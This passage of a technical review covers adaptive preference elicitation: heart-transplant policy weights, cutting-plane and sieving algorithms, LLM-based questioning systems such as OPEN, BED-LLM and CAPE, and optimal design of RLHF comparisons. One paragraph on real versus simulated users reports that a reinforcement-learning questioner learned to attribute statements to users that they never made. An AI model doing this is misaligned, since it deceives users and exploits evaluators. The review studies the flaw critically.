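In an earlier study, *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, 193 online workers compared policies for allocating critical care beds to COVID-19 patients. They saw each policy's results, which were the life-years saved and the survival and access in each age group. Each person answered ten adaptive questions and ten random ones, and a program used each set of answers to recommend one of 25 policies. The adaptive questions came from *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020),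 a method that tries to make the recommendation as good as possible in the worst case. At the end, participants chose between the two recommendations. Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 chose the one based on adaptive questions and 61 chose the other. This is one of the few direct comparisons of adaptive and random questions in real people, and it tests the recommendation itself instead of an estimated weight.

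### A linear utility over six goals

Zilberstein and colleagues describe a system by its scores $x_1,\dots,x_6$ on six goals, each rescaled so that 0 is the bottom of a fixed range and 1 is the top. They assume that a person values the system at

$$u(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{6} w_j x_j, \qquad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j = 1.$$

The table shows a pair of options from the study's interface. The last column shows how much each goal adds to option B's lead, calculated using the average weights the study eventually found.

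| Goal | Range | Average weight | Option A | Option B | Added to B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 5–22 | 0.37 | 9.7 | 10.4 | +0.015 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year on the list | 50–100% | 0.28 | 53.5% | 67.4% | +0.078 |
| Patients who get a heart within a year | 40–100% | 0.12 | 77.1% | 75.2% | −0.004 |
| Transplant rate, patients from poor areas | 20–80% | 0.09 | 62.6% | 57.2% | −0.008 |
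| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 20–80% | 0.10 | 26.0% | 26.8% | +0.001 |
| Miles each heart travels (fewer is better) | 0–1,000 | 0.04 | 854 | 805 | +0.002 |

Option B scores 0.084 higher, almost entirely because more patients survive the wait. Each weight measures the value of moving from the worst end of a range to the best, so it means little without the range. If the range for life-years were half as wide, a person with the same preferences would give life-years a smaller weight.

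A linear utility also keeps the trade-off between goals constant. With these weights, one more year of life per heart is worth 3.9 percentage points of waitlist survival, whether survival is 55% or 95%. A linear utility therefore can't represent the values of someone who thinks preventing deaths becomes more urgent as survival falls.

### Cutting away possible weights

Suppose only three goals mattered: life-years, waitlist survival and the transplant rate in poor areas. All the possible ways to weight them form a triangle. Each corner represents a person who cares about a single goal, and the center represents equal weights. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses the same picture to show what an answer reveals about a person's weights.

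The first question compares two systems that tie on the third goal. One is better on life-years and the other on waitlist survival, each by a fifth of that goal's range. If the person picks the system with more life-years, they must weight life-years more than waitlist survival, which rules out half of the triangle of possible weights.

The program then finds a central point in the remaining half, defined as the point whose distances to the new cut and the original triangle's three sides have the largest product. Its weights here are 0.59 on life-years, 0.16 on survival and 0.25 on poor areas. The next question offers two options that a person with exactly those weights would value equally. For example, it might set 1.7 more years of life per heart against a transplant rate 14 points higher in poor areas. The answer rules out 58% of the remaining weights if the person chooses the extra years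 and 42% if they choose the higher transplant rate, whereas a random question might rule out only a small fraction.

Real questions vary all six goals at once. Many ties are possible, and the program picks one that cuts across the region of remaining weights where it is widest. This accounts for uncertainty that the near-tie method in the kidney simulations left out. People can also answer "too close to call", which leaves only a thin strip of weights around the line.

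This cutting-plane method usually narrows the range of possible weights quickly, but it can stall when the researcher wants high precision. Nobody can say in advance how many questions it will need.

### Sieving the remaining candidates

If 30 questions haven't narrowed the weights enough, the program switches to a sieving method. Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025) developed this method in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* to find the best of many options using only comparisons.

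Zilberstein and colleagues use it to find a person's weights. They consider only imaginary systems whose squared scores add up to 1. The person's favorite among these has scores in the same proportions as their weights, so finding the favorite reveals the weights. For example, if a person weights two goals in the ratio 4 to 3, the weights are 0.8 and 0.6 when scaled so that their squares also add up to 1. The system with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 is then worth $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, while one with scores of 1 and 0 is worth 0.8 and one with scores of 0.6 and 0.8 is worth 0.96.

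The program begins with a grid of millions of candidates, fine enough that one of them is close to any possible favorite.

1. It discards every candidate that can't beat the current best guess under any weights that fit the earlier answers.
2. It draws a small random sample from the rest, and the person ranks the sample by comparing pairs.
3. It works out which other candidates must be worse than the top-ranked one. If the person prefers P to Q, then changing Q into P is an improvement, and with a linear utility the same change is an improvement from any starting point. Any candidate that the program can reach from the top-ranked one by undoing such improvements must be worse, and it discards those too.
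4. It repeats the sampling and discarding until few candidates remain, and the person compares those directly.

On average, each round of the basic sieve removes at least half of the candidates. If the answers are accurate, the final weights are within a chosen distance of the true ones. The researchers set this distance at 0.05 on the squared scale.

The first test of the methods used simulated people with six goals and no response noise. Random questions never reached the target within 250 questions, even though the program used the answers the same way the cutting-plane method does. Sieving alone took more than 100 questions at high precision, and cutting alone took up to about 50. Combining the two took fewer questions than either alone, and about as many as a method by Ge and colleagues that repeatedly halves the range of one weight at a time.

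### How many questions the theory requires

Zilberstein and colleagues justify the linear formula partly by proving that a weaker assumption can make it hard to find a system two people both approve of. Suppose a utility is only monotone, meaning that doing better on some goals and no worse on the rest never makes a system less valuable. Consider the systems that do well on exactly half of the goals and badly on the others. None of them is at least as good as another on every goal, so a person could approve of any subset, and knowing their opinion of one system doesn't help predict their opinion of the others. To find a system they both approve of, two such people have to exchange an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of goals.

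Six goals give only 20 of these half-good systems, compared with 184,756 for 20 goals. The proof is therefore a weak reason to assume linearity in this study, and the case for linearity has to rest on how well the formula predicts people's answers.

Linear utilities need far fewer questions. To pin down $d$ weights to within $\epsilon$, a researcher has to distinguish roughly $(1/\epsilon)^{d-1}$ possibilities. Each question has at most three answers, so $Q$ questions can produce at most $3^Q$ different sets of answers, and

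$$3^{Q} \gtrsim (1/\epsilon)^{d-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q \gtrsim (d-1)\log_3(1/\epsilon).$$

The minimum is thus on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$. Ignoring constants, six goals and an error of 0.05 require about 14 questions, or 22 if people never call a tie. The method by Ge and colleagues comes close to this order. The guaranteed limit for the combined method is on the order of

$$d^2\log^2(1/\epsilon)\,\log\!\big(d\log(1/\epsilon)\big),$$

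plus the 30 opening questions. For the same case this is more than 900, so the guarantee is far weaker than the method's actual performance.

Ge and colleagues also prove that the choice of questions can matter more than the number. If one option in every pair is better on all goals, error-free answers provide no information about the weights, however many there are. A model fitted to such data could predict similar choices perfectly and still get the weights completely wrong.

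### Worst cases and probabilities

The cutting and sieving methods only separate weights that fit the answers from weights that don't, which requires no prior and no formula for how often people make mistakes. Unlike the Bayesian methods in earlier sections, they don't assign probabilities to weights or score questions by expected information gain. They also guarantee a maximum error, whereas a Bayesian method gives a probability. Zilberstein and colleagues prefer them for these reasons, and because Bayesian calculations can be slow.

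But the guarantee holds only if every answer agrees with the person's true weights to within a set margin, which was 0.01 for the cuts in the study. If someone clicks the wrong button on a pair that differs by more than that, the cut permanently removes their true weights. Bayesian updating could recover from such a mistake. The simulations didn't include a Bayesian method, so they can't show which approach would do better with the same people.

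One test did include noise, with the simulated person misjudging the gap between two systems by a random amount of up to 0.1. The combined method had about 30% less error than the one by Ge and colleagues, which is one major reason Zilberstein and colleagues chose the combined method. Its error was still as high as about 0.35, seven times the target. With two goals, an error of that size could reverse the order of the weights, turning 0.57 and 0.43 into 0.39 and 0.61.

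### What 26 people answered

Zilberstein and colleagues sent the survey to members of academic communities, and 26 people completed it. Fourteen had doctorates, and 15 lived in the northeastern United States. The published demographics don't say whether anyone was a transplant patient or surgeon. The researchers note that 26 is comparable to the number of large US heart transplant centers, but this similarity doesn't make the group representative of those centers or of the public. Another 22 people quit after an average of about eight questions, and the researchers excluded them. If an official consultation lost nearly half of its participants, its organizers would have to ask whether those who left held different values.

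Those who finished needed 39.8 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. They then answered ten random questions that the program didn't use to estimate their weights. The table shows how often the weights predicted these answers. With a margin of 0.1, a wrong prediction still counts as correct if the weights favored the other option by less than 0.1.

| Margin | All answers | Without "too close to call" |
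|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

The top row is the fairest measure because a margin of 0.1 is generous. Under the average weights, the two options in the earlier table differ by only 0.084, so a model with those weights would have counted as correct whichever option the person chose, even though one had 692 fewer deaths a year. The bottom row is more useful for checking the guarantee. If people had used fixed linear weights and answered to within 0.01, their estimated weights should rarely have missed by more than 0.1, but they missed by more than that on about 9% of answers.

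The study didn't repeat any questions, so its results can't show how many of the misses came from response noise rather than a wrong formula. It also never used random questions to learn participants' preferences, so the evidence that adaptive questions saved effort comes only from the simulations.

To look for values that a linear formula would miss, the researchers invited people to explain their choices in words, and 13 did. Three language models then used each person's earlier answers and explanations to predict the ten remaining answers. Their accuracy was between 65% and 73%, compared with 82% for the linear weights in the same group. When the language models also received the linear weights, the best reached 79%. Using a language model only for choices that were close calls under the linear model gave an accuracy of at most 78%.

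The explanations therefore didn't help, but the test was small. It had 130 answers, so the gap between 82% and 79% is four answers. At least two of the three language models were also small (GPT-5.4 mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral), and a stronger model might make better use of what people wrote.

People weighted the goals quite differently. The standard deviation was 0.20 for the weight on waitlist survival and 0.16 for the weight on hard-to-match patients, which was larger than that weight's average. Zilberstein and colleagues used the mean weights, which amounts to maximizing the group's average utility. They acknowledge other ways of combining the weights, including some that discourage lying.

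Lying would be a real concern in an official version. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that small rural hospitals gain when hearts can travel further, while urban hospitals lose. Asking about results doesn't remove this motive, because a rural surgeon who sees "miles each heart travels" on the screen can tell that playing down distance would help their hospital.

### From weights to a policy

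The researchers then needed a policy that scored well under the average weights. They used records of real patients and donors from January to March 2019 to calculate the best allocation for a planner who knew which patients and hearts would arrive later. They trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without that knowledge, and tested it on the rest of 2019. The greedy policy in the table ignores the survey and gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in years of life.

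| Result | Current US policy | Greedy | Optimized | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year waitlist survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Heart within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, poor areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
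| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Elicited utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best in hindsight | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The current policy achieves 0.66 of the best possible utility and the optimized policy 0.95. Both figures use utility weights estimated from the survey of 26 respondents, so they don't test whether those weights are right. Even with badly mistaken weights, the same procedure could have found a policy that scored just as high. A better test would show people the results of the actual policies and ask which they prefer, much as the COVID-19 study did with its last question.

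Most of the improvement over the current policy doesn't depend on the survey. Years of life account for about nine-tenths of the gain in utility, and the greedy policy, which needs no survey, already reaches 0.92. Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*, had also found the current policy considerably inferior to greedy matching on years of life gained. The elicited weights account for the increase from 0.92 to 0.95, mainly through more transplants for poor patients and patients who are hard to match.

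For the same reason, errors in the weights are unlikely to change the conclusion that the optimized policy is better than the current one. The optimized policy does better on every goal except distance, which had an average weight of 0.04. If the other five weights kept their proportions, distance would need more than half of the total weight for the current policy to come out ahead.

The ratios are less reliable than the ranking because they depend on where zero is set. Comparisons show how much a change is worth to someone, but not which system is worth zero. If the scale for years of life started at 0 instead of 5, with each year worth the same as before, the current policy would score 0.73 and the optimized one 0.96.

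The gains in years of life are also predictions, from statistical models that estimated how long each patient would have lived with and without each heart. The models used data from 1987 to 2022, which includes the test months. A policy that favors large predicted gains will tend to pick patients for whom the models overestimate the gain, so the real improvement is probably smaller than the predicted jump from 4.5 to 10.1 years.

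Hospitals would also respond to a new policy, which a replay of old records can't show. In their paper on incentives, Anagnostides and colleagues report that the share of patients on a type of temporary heart pump rose from 7.0% to 24.9% after the 2018 rules gave those patients higher priority.

### Eliciting a welfare concept

The heart study estimates how much people care about different goals. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, use adaptive questions to estimate how someone trades off harm to different groups. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the population and suffers harm $s_g$, they measure total harm by

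$$M_p(s)=\Big(\sum_g w_g\, s_g^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

When $p=1$, this measure is average harm, the utilitarian measure. As $p$ grows, the worst-off group counts for more, and in the limit only that group matters. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) describes the corresponding family of measures for benefits.

Suppose two groups are the same size. One plan harms them by 0 and 6, and another harms both by 4. The first plan has the lower average harm, but the second is better for the worst-off group. The two plans tie when $p$ is about 1.71, so a person's choice between them shows whether their $p$ is above or below that number. A binary search then narrows the range, and the number of questions grows only logarithmically with the precision required.

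Becquey and colleagues tried this on four language models: GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Llama 4. The search took ten questions or fewer on average and never more than 25. But in a scenario about disaster relief, the result depended on where the search began. When it started from $p=1$, all the models came out as roughly utilitarian, and when it started from the opposite extreme, their answers tended to favor the worst-off group. Becquey and colleagues suspect the models' answers followed the view the first questions seemed to imply. They suggest mixing in random dilemmas to weaken the effect.

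## Language models that ask users about their preferences

In the studies described so far, researchers decided beforehand what people's preferences could be about. They listed features of patients in the kidney studies and six goals in the heart study. Nobody has made such a list for a person who asks a chatbot to explain a diagnosis or help with a difficult letter. That person may care about tone, length, frankness about bad news, or something no researcher would have thought of.

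Language models can suggest what might matter to a user, phrase questions about it and interpret the replies. They are less reliable at tracking what is still uncertain about the user's preferences, which Bayesian methods do well. Several research teams have tried to combine the two.

### Dividing the work between two models

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, introduced an early system of this kind, called OPEN, and tested it on recommending news articles. It works as follows:

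1. The language model GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
2. A Bayesian model gives each feature a weight. Every weight starts at zero on average, with a wider prior for features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. The program considers every comparison between two imaginary articles with two features each, 990 in all, and picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
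4. GPT-4 turns that comparison into an ordinary question and writes an example article for each option.
5. The user's answer updates the weights through the same logistic formula as in the city grant example.

The researchers recruited about 40 people online for each of six combinations of questioning and prediction. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then made 15 choices, each between two real *New York Times* articles. The score measured how much and how early predictions of these choices improved on the predictions made before the first question.

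When the Bayesian model made the predictions, OPEN's comparisons worked better than those GPT-4 generated by itself. This suggests that calculating information gain helped, but the study had no random-question baseline, so GPT-4's own comparisons may just have been poor. The wording of the comparisons also mattered. When participants had to interpret the lists of features themselves, the predictions were much worse, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

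The Bayesian model also improved more than GPT-4 when both made predictions from the same answers. This comparison is less clear because the score measures improvement from each method's own starting point. The Bayesian model's weights start at zero on average, so its first predictions are only guesses. GPT-4 may already be able to predict which articles most people would pick, which would leave it less room to improve.

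When GPT-4 made the predictions, its open-ended questions did far better than either kind of comparison, though the complete OPEN system scored higher. Handa and colleagues suggest combining open-ended questions with the Bayesian model. A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, while a user who answers in a sentence can mention a feature that nobody had listed.

### When something is missing from the list

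OPEN's ten features stay fixed throughout the conversation. If the list leaves out something the user cares about, the choice model is misspecified, and the language model's wording can make the error worse.

Suppose a resident gives a weight of 0.4 to fairness, 0.2 to total benefit and 0.4 to whether residents helped draw up the plan. The program models only fairness and benefit. The language model happens to write examples in which residents helped draw up every fairer plan. The resident's answers then look like those of someone who gives fairness a weight of 0.8. Later the city compares a fair plan written by officials with a more beneficial plan that residents helped draw up. The program predicts that this resident will prefer the fair plan by 0.8 to 0.2, but they prefer the other one by 0.6 to 0.4.

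Handa and colleagues propose that future systems could look for new features when the model becomes more uncertain. That wouldn't help here, because the resident's answers fit the wrong model perfectly, so each one makes the program more certain.

Another approach is to look for missing features during the conversation. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) asked 21 people to define respectful behavior for a simulated agent that picks apples near its neighbors' orchards, and nine others to define ethical behavior for self-driving cars. Participants watched a varied set of examples and explained whether the behavior was acceptable. GPT-4 Turbo then guessed which features they were relying on and suggested others. For example, if someone judged the agent only by whether it stayed in its own orchard, the system might ask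 whether picking up garbage or stealing apples should count too. Participants could revise their earlier explanations, and the system then asked about the examples it was least sure of.

Participants defined respect in very different ways, and the system captured their individual definitions significantly more accurately than the baselines did. But someone who had never thought about garbage may include it only because the system brought it up. Blair and colleagues want people to reflect and refine their definitions, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a fault, but it makes it hard to tell whether the person already held a value or got it from the system. Researchers could check by suggesting different features to randomly chosen groups and seeing whether their definitions follow the suggestions.

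*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) describes a way to choose questions when several models are possible. It scores each question by what the answer $Y$ would reveal about both the model $M$ and its parameters $\Theta$:

$$I(Y;M,\Theta)=I(Y;M)+I(Y;\Theta\mid M).$$

If one model includes residents' involvement and another doesn't, comparing two plans that differ only in that involvement could score well on the first term. However, someone or something has to propose the larger model first. The total also doesn't favor either kind of information. In the earlier example with two theories and cautious or bold gamblers, both questions would score 0.53 bits, although only one of them tests the theories.

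### Using a language model as the choice model

OPEN takes its features from a language model but still assumes that people add up weighted features. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the weighted sum with a language model's predictions of the user's answers. In its film recommendation task, the program tries to infer a paragraph describing the user's tastes. The language model writes a set of possible paragraphs and estimates the probability that a person who fits each one would give each answer to a candidate question. The program uses these probabilities to calculate each question's expected information gain. After each answer, it discards paragraphs that make any of the user's answers too unlikely, and the language model writes new ones.

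They illustrate the calculation with 20 Questions, a game in which one player has to guess who or what the other is thinking of. With several celebrities still possible, asking whether the person is European would gain 0.80 bits. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal would gain only 0.01 bits, because the answer would be hard to predict even if the player knew who it was, as with question C in the city grant example.

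The table shows how often GPT-4o won the game, with 100 targets in each category.

| How the program chose questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o simply asked | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| GPT-4o reasoned first, then asked | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| GPT-4o judged which candidate question was best | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Calculated gain, guesses not checked against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |
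| Calculated gain, guesses checked (BED-LLM) | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Across six language models, the full method won 37 percentage points more often than simply asking. The fourth row shows that the calculation helps little if the program's beliefs are wrong. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models often proposed answers that contradicted information they already had, and became confident too early.

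The gain was smaller for film preferences. The program asked each of 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films. The language model playing the user then rated them. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those based on simply asking, most clearly when the questioner and the user were different kinds of language model. Choosing the questions with the least predictable answers did not improve on simply asking.

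With this method, the choice model is the language model's prediction of how a certain kind of person would answer. This is more flexible than a weighted sum, since a paragraph describing the person can express a rule such as "any dependents count, but the number doesn't matter", but it is also harder to check. In an interview about values, the language model might interpret a nurse's answers using a stereotype of nurses, and researchers would have no weight to inspect. Choudhury and colleagues tested for misspecification by using one language model to ask questions and another to answer them, and their method kept its advantage. However, two language models trained on similar text probably share more assumptions about people than either shares with a particular person.

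Checking guesses against earlier answers can also make the interview sensitive to user mistakes. If the threshold for discarding a paragraph is strict, one careless answer can rule out the correct description for the rest of the interview, as it can in the cutting-plane method for heart transplants.

### Simply letting the model ask

All these calculations would be unnecessary if language models asked good questions unaided. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on ten reasoning tasks in which simulated users had hidden preferences about how an answer should be explained. The models could ask up to five questions but asked only 1.42 on average. In 29% of cases, a model's attempt to personalize its answer fit the user's preferences worse than a generic answer.

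Newer models may do better. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) measured information gain in a geographical guessing game and found that models with stronger reasoning asked more informative questions, especially early on. Unlike many questions about values, every question in the game has a clear answer. The six models in the BED-LLM tests, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the 37-point advantage is probably out of date.

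Developers can also train a model to ask users about their preferences. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to ask broad questions before detailed ones. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), a language model learned to imitate a Bayesian program that chooses questions by expected information gain. Imitating the program avoids most of the computation during a conversation, but the skill did not carry over to tasks left out of the training. A model trained this way to ask about films might therefore be no better than an untrained one at asking about moral issues.

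### Learning from other people's complete profiles

A short conversation can reveal more if the program starts with information about which preferences tend to go together. Suppose half of users want detailed explanations. Of those who do, 80% also want worked examples, compared with 30% of the rest. A user's answer about detail then also provides, on average, 0.19 bits of information about whether they want worked examples.

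*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, originally named Pep, a system built on this idea. It learns the correlations beforehand from users whose preferences are all known. It then asks a new user about one preference at a time, updates its predictions for all the others by Bayesian inference, and passes the predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the answer. Its statistical model is a set of linear regressions with about 12,000 parameters in total.

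The researchers tested it on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems from PrefDisco, with up to five questions per simulated user. The score is zero for a generic answer and 100% for an answer written with full knowledge of the user's profile.

| Method | Medical | Mathematics | Social | Commonsense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model simply asks | 22% | 29% | 31% | 18% | 25% |
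| Same model trained by reinforcement learning | 71% | 76% | 71% | 55% | 68.5% |
| No questions, average preferences assumed | 73% | 74% | 82% | 72% | 75.5% |
| CAPE | 77% | 80% | 87% | 78% | 80.8% |

Asking each user five questions scored 80.8%, only about five percentage points more than the 75.5% from asking nothing and assuming that everyone has average preferences. Bose and colleagues emphasize the larger difference, between 80.8% and 68.5%.

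They also report that CAPE needs 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer questions than the reinforcement learning system. The ratio was 2.5 for mathematics and 7 for medicine. On the social and commonsense problems, the reinforcement learning system didn't reach CAPE's one-question score even after 15 questions. It also did much worse on those two sets than asking no questions, so the highest ratios mainly reflect its poor performance there.

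The trained system had learned to ask nearly everyone the same questions. When two users answered a question differently, it gave them different next questions at most 28% of the time, and never on the mathematics problems. CAPE did so 39% to 62% of the time.

Adapting the questions contributed little. In one test, five adaptive questions closed 24% of the gap between assuming average preferences and knowing the full profile, while five random questions closed 21%. Six random questions did as well as five adaptive ones. On the judge's original five-point scale, random questions scored 0.01 below the best adaptive rule. Almost all of CAPE's advantage came from the correlations it had learned from other users. Without them, it scored close to assuming average preferences, however many questions it asked.

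In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to questions in ordinary language. They train a language model to simulate a person's future answers and use the simulations to find the question that would reduce uncertainty most. Their tests include opinion polls, which are closer to values than preferences about explanations are. The method predicted answers better than the baselines did.

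### What happens to unusual users

Learned correlations pull the estimate of a person's preferences toward the average of people who gave similar answers, so they work worst for people who don't resemble the others. Hierarchical priors have the same weakness.

In the case of worked examples, one in five users who want detail don't want examples. Once a user has asked for detail, the program's prior gives an 80% probability that they want examples too. Asking about examples would resolve 0.72 bits of uncertainty, compared with one bit for an unrelated preference on which users are evenly split. A program that always asks about the most uncertain preference will ask about the other one first. With only five questions, it may never ask about examples, and the unusual user will get them anyway. The prior causes this error and also makes the program less likely to ask the question that would correct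 it.

The same could happen to a vegetarian who supports medical experiments on animals. If most vegetarians in the training data oppose such experiments, the program may infer that this one does too and not ask. An interviewer could reserve one question in each conversation for a preference that the program already predicts with confidence. It could also show people their inferred profile and let them correct it. Bose and colleagues also recommend allowing corrections.

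They report results averaged over all users, which don't show how often the method gets unusual users' preferences wrong. They also removed any criterion that fewer than three users cared about, which leaves out the rarest preferences.

### Real and simulated users

The OPEN and apple-picking studies had real participants, but BED-LLM's film users and all the users in the PrefDisco and CAPE tests were language models playing a role. A simulated user follows a written profile and has exact preferences that don't change, so it meets nearly all the assumptions that real people violated in the kidney studies.

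Bose and colleagues rely on PrefDisco's human evaluation to support their simulation. In that evaluation, described by Li and colleagues, three people judged which attributes were relevant in 20 scenarios, with moderate agreement. This tests whether the list of preferences is sensible, but not whether simulated users answer questions as real people would, or whether their preferences are correlated in the same way as real people's. The correlations matter most for CAPE, because its advantage depends on them.

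Simulated users can also hide mistakes that a person would notice. In a variant of the reinforcement learning system, the simulated user was more cooperative and added a sentence or two to each answer. The system learned to begin its questions with "You mentioned" and refer to things the user had never said, and the simulated user answered as if it had said them.

Direct comparisons of real and simulated users give further reason for caution. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) tested the same methods of inferring preferences on both groups. The simulated users exaggerated their preferences, which made them easier to infer, but the methods did not help with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared the two groups on tasks that AI agents carry out for users. Simulated users led researchers to overestimate the agents' success on moderately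 difficult tasks and underestimate it on the hardest ones, even when the real users were American, the group that language models were expected to imitate best. *PRISM-X* (2026) pairs each real participant with a simulated one based on their demographics and self-described values. Using a similar design for CAPE would show whether correlations learned from simulated profiles also hold for the people they are based on.

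### Stated preferences and values

CAPE's 80.8% measures how well an answer matches a user's stated preferences, which are mostly about presentation, such as jargon, detail and storytelling. An explanation could match the requested style exactly and still mislead the user.

Matching a user's preferred style can work against something the user cares about more. Li and colleagues found that personalizing answers reduced accuracy on mathematical problems by 3.5%, though it increased accuracy on social reasoning by 3.1%. They therefore count an answer as successful only if it is correct. Correctness is easy to add as a separate condition because the problems have known answers. Before adding a value such as honesty toward a frightened patient, someone would have to notice that it was missing from the list.

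Researchers also disagree about what the program should predict. In CAPE, the user's stated preferences count as correct, while in OPEN their choices between articles do. In the OPEN study, Handa and colleagues asked participants to rank the ten features by importance, and these rankings predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned. This is partly because a ranking doesn't show how much more one feature matters than the next. OPEN's own weights also predicted less well when the researchers reduced them to a ranking. But people may also rank the features by what they would like to care about. A reader who ranks science first and then picks a celebrity story may regard the pick as a lapse or the ranking as wishful thinking, and neither group of researchers asked participants which they would stand by.

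## Choosing which comparisons train a reward model

Before releasing a chatbot, developers usually train it with a single reward model, built by pooling many paid annotators' comparisons of replies. This model shapes the replies every user gets, whereas a chatbot that questions one user learns only about that user. Developers can use experimental design methods to choose which pairs of replies the annotators compare.

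### Where a design method fits in

In standard RLHF, developers first fine-tune a language model on examples written by people. According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most developers then collect comparisons once, from a model that doesn't change during collection.

The reward model scores each reply. The logistic formula from the city grant, with $\beta$ set to 1, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers the first reply.

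Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model. It scores a reply by dividing the language model's current probability of producing it by the probability at the start of training, then taking the logarithm and multiplying by a constant. Developers adjust the language model until these scores fit the annotators' choices.

Both methods need labeled pairs. Developers can generate replies cheaply, but paying people to judge them is expensive, especially when the judges are doctors or other experts. Sixteen replies to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, so developers have many to choose from.

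### The information in one comparison

Let $z$ be the difference between two replies' scores and $p$ the probability that an annotator prefers the first. If $a$ is 1 when they prefer the first reply and 0 otherwise, the log-probability of their answer is $a\log p+(1-a)\log(1-p)$. Under the logistic formula, $dp/dz=p(1-p)$, so the slope of this log-probability with respect to $z$ is $a-p$. Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely an answer pins down a parameter, is the variance of that slope:

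$$I(z)=\mathbb{E}[(a-p)^2]=p(1-p).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, one answer gives 0.25 units of Fisher information about the difference in scores if annotators split 50–50 on the pair, and 0.09 if they split 90–10. A developer therefore needs about 2.8 times as many answers for the 90–10 pair to estimate the difference equally precisely.

But the developer wants the reward model's weights, not the score difference for one pair. Suppose $z=\theta^\top d$, where $d$ lists how the two replies differ on each feature and $\theta$ holds the weights. The information about the weights is then $p(1-p)\,dd^\top$, which also depends on how much the replies differ. If there is only one feature, two replies that don't differ on it split annotators 50–50 but provide no information about its weight, as with question C in the city grant example. If that weight is 1, the most informative difference is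 about 2.4 points, where annotators choose the better reply 92% of the time. An even split is highly informative only when the replies differ a lot in ways that cancel out, for example when one is much more honest and the other much more tactful.

### Covering every quality

Each comparison gives information about only one combination of weights. If every pair contrasts honesty with tact, the developer learns nothing about how much annotators care about brevity. D-optimal design avoids such gaps by choosing pairs that maximize the determinant of the total information matrix. The determinant is close to zero if any combination of weights remains almost unknown, and a larger determinant means the region of plausible weights has a smaller volume.

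If $\Sigma$ is the current covariance matrix of the weights, another pair raises the logarithm of the determinant by

$$\log\!\big(1+p(1-p)\,d^\top\Sigma\,d\big),$$

a formula that Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a university course, uses for both reward models and DPO. When the posterior is roughly Gaussian, half of this amount is the information gain, so D-optimal design is close to the usual rule in adaptive design.

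Suppose the weights on honesty and tact each start with a precision of 1. Annotators judge ten pairs that differ only in honesty, by one point each, and split about evenly. The precision of the honesty weight rises to 3.5, while the precision of the tact weight stays at 1. An eleventh honesty pair would add 0.07 to the natural logarithm of the product of the two precisions, while a pair that differs only in tact, by one point, would add 0.22. Even if annotators split 90–10 on the tact pair, it would add 0.09 and still be the better question.

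### From pairs to lists

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extended D-optimal design from pairs to lists, in which an annotator ranks several answers to one question. They represent each list by a matrix $A_i$ whose columns are the differences between its answers. Their method, Dope, finds the probabilities $\pi(i)$ of asking about each list that maximize

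$$\log\det\sum_i \pi(i)\,A_iA_i^\top.$$

These probabilities provably also minimize the uncertainty about the worst-estimated list. A design for $m$ features needs at most $m(m+1)/2$ lists (666 for 36 features), however many there are to choose from.

Mukherjee and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the errors. When annotators rate each answer, the largest squared error after $n$ questions is at most on the order of $m^2/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For rankings of $K$ answers, the bound is $K^6$ times larger, which is 64 times for pairs and 15,625 times for lists of five, though they suspect that this can be improved. The expected number of wrongly ordered pairs falls exponentially with the number of questions, but more slowly if some answers are nearly tied.

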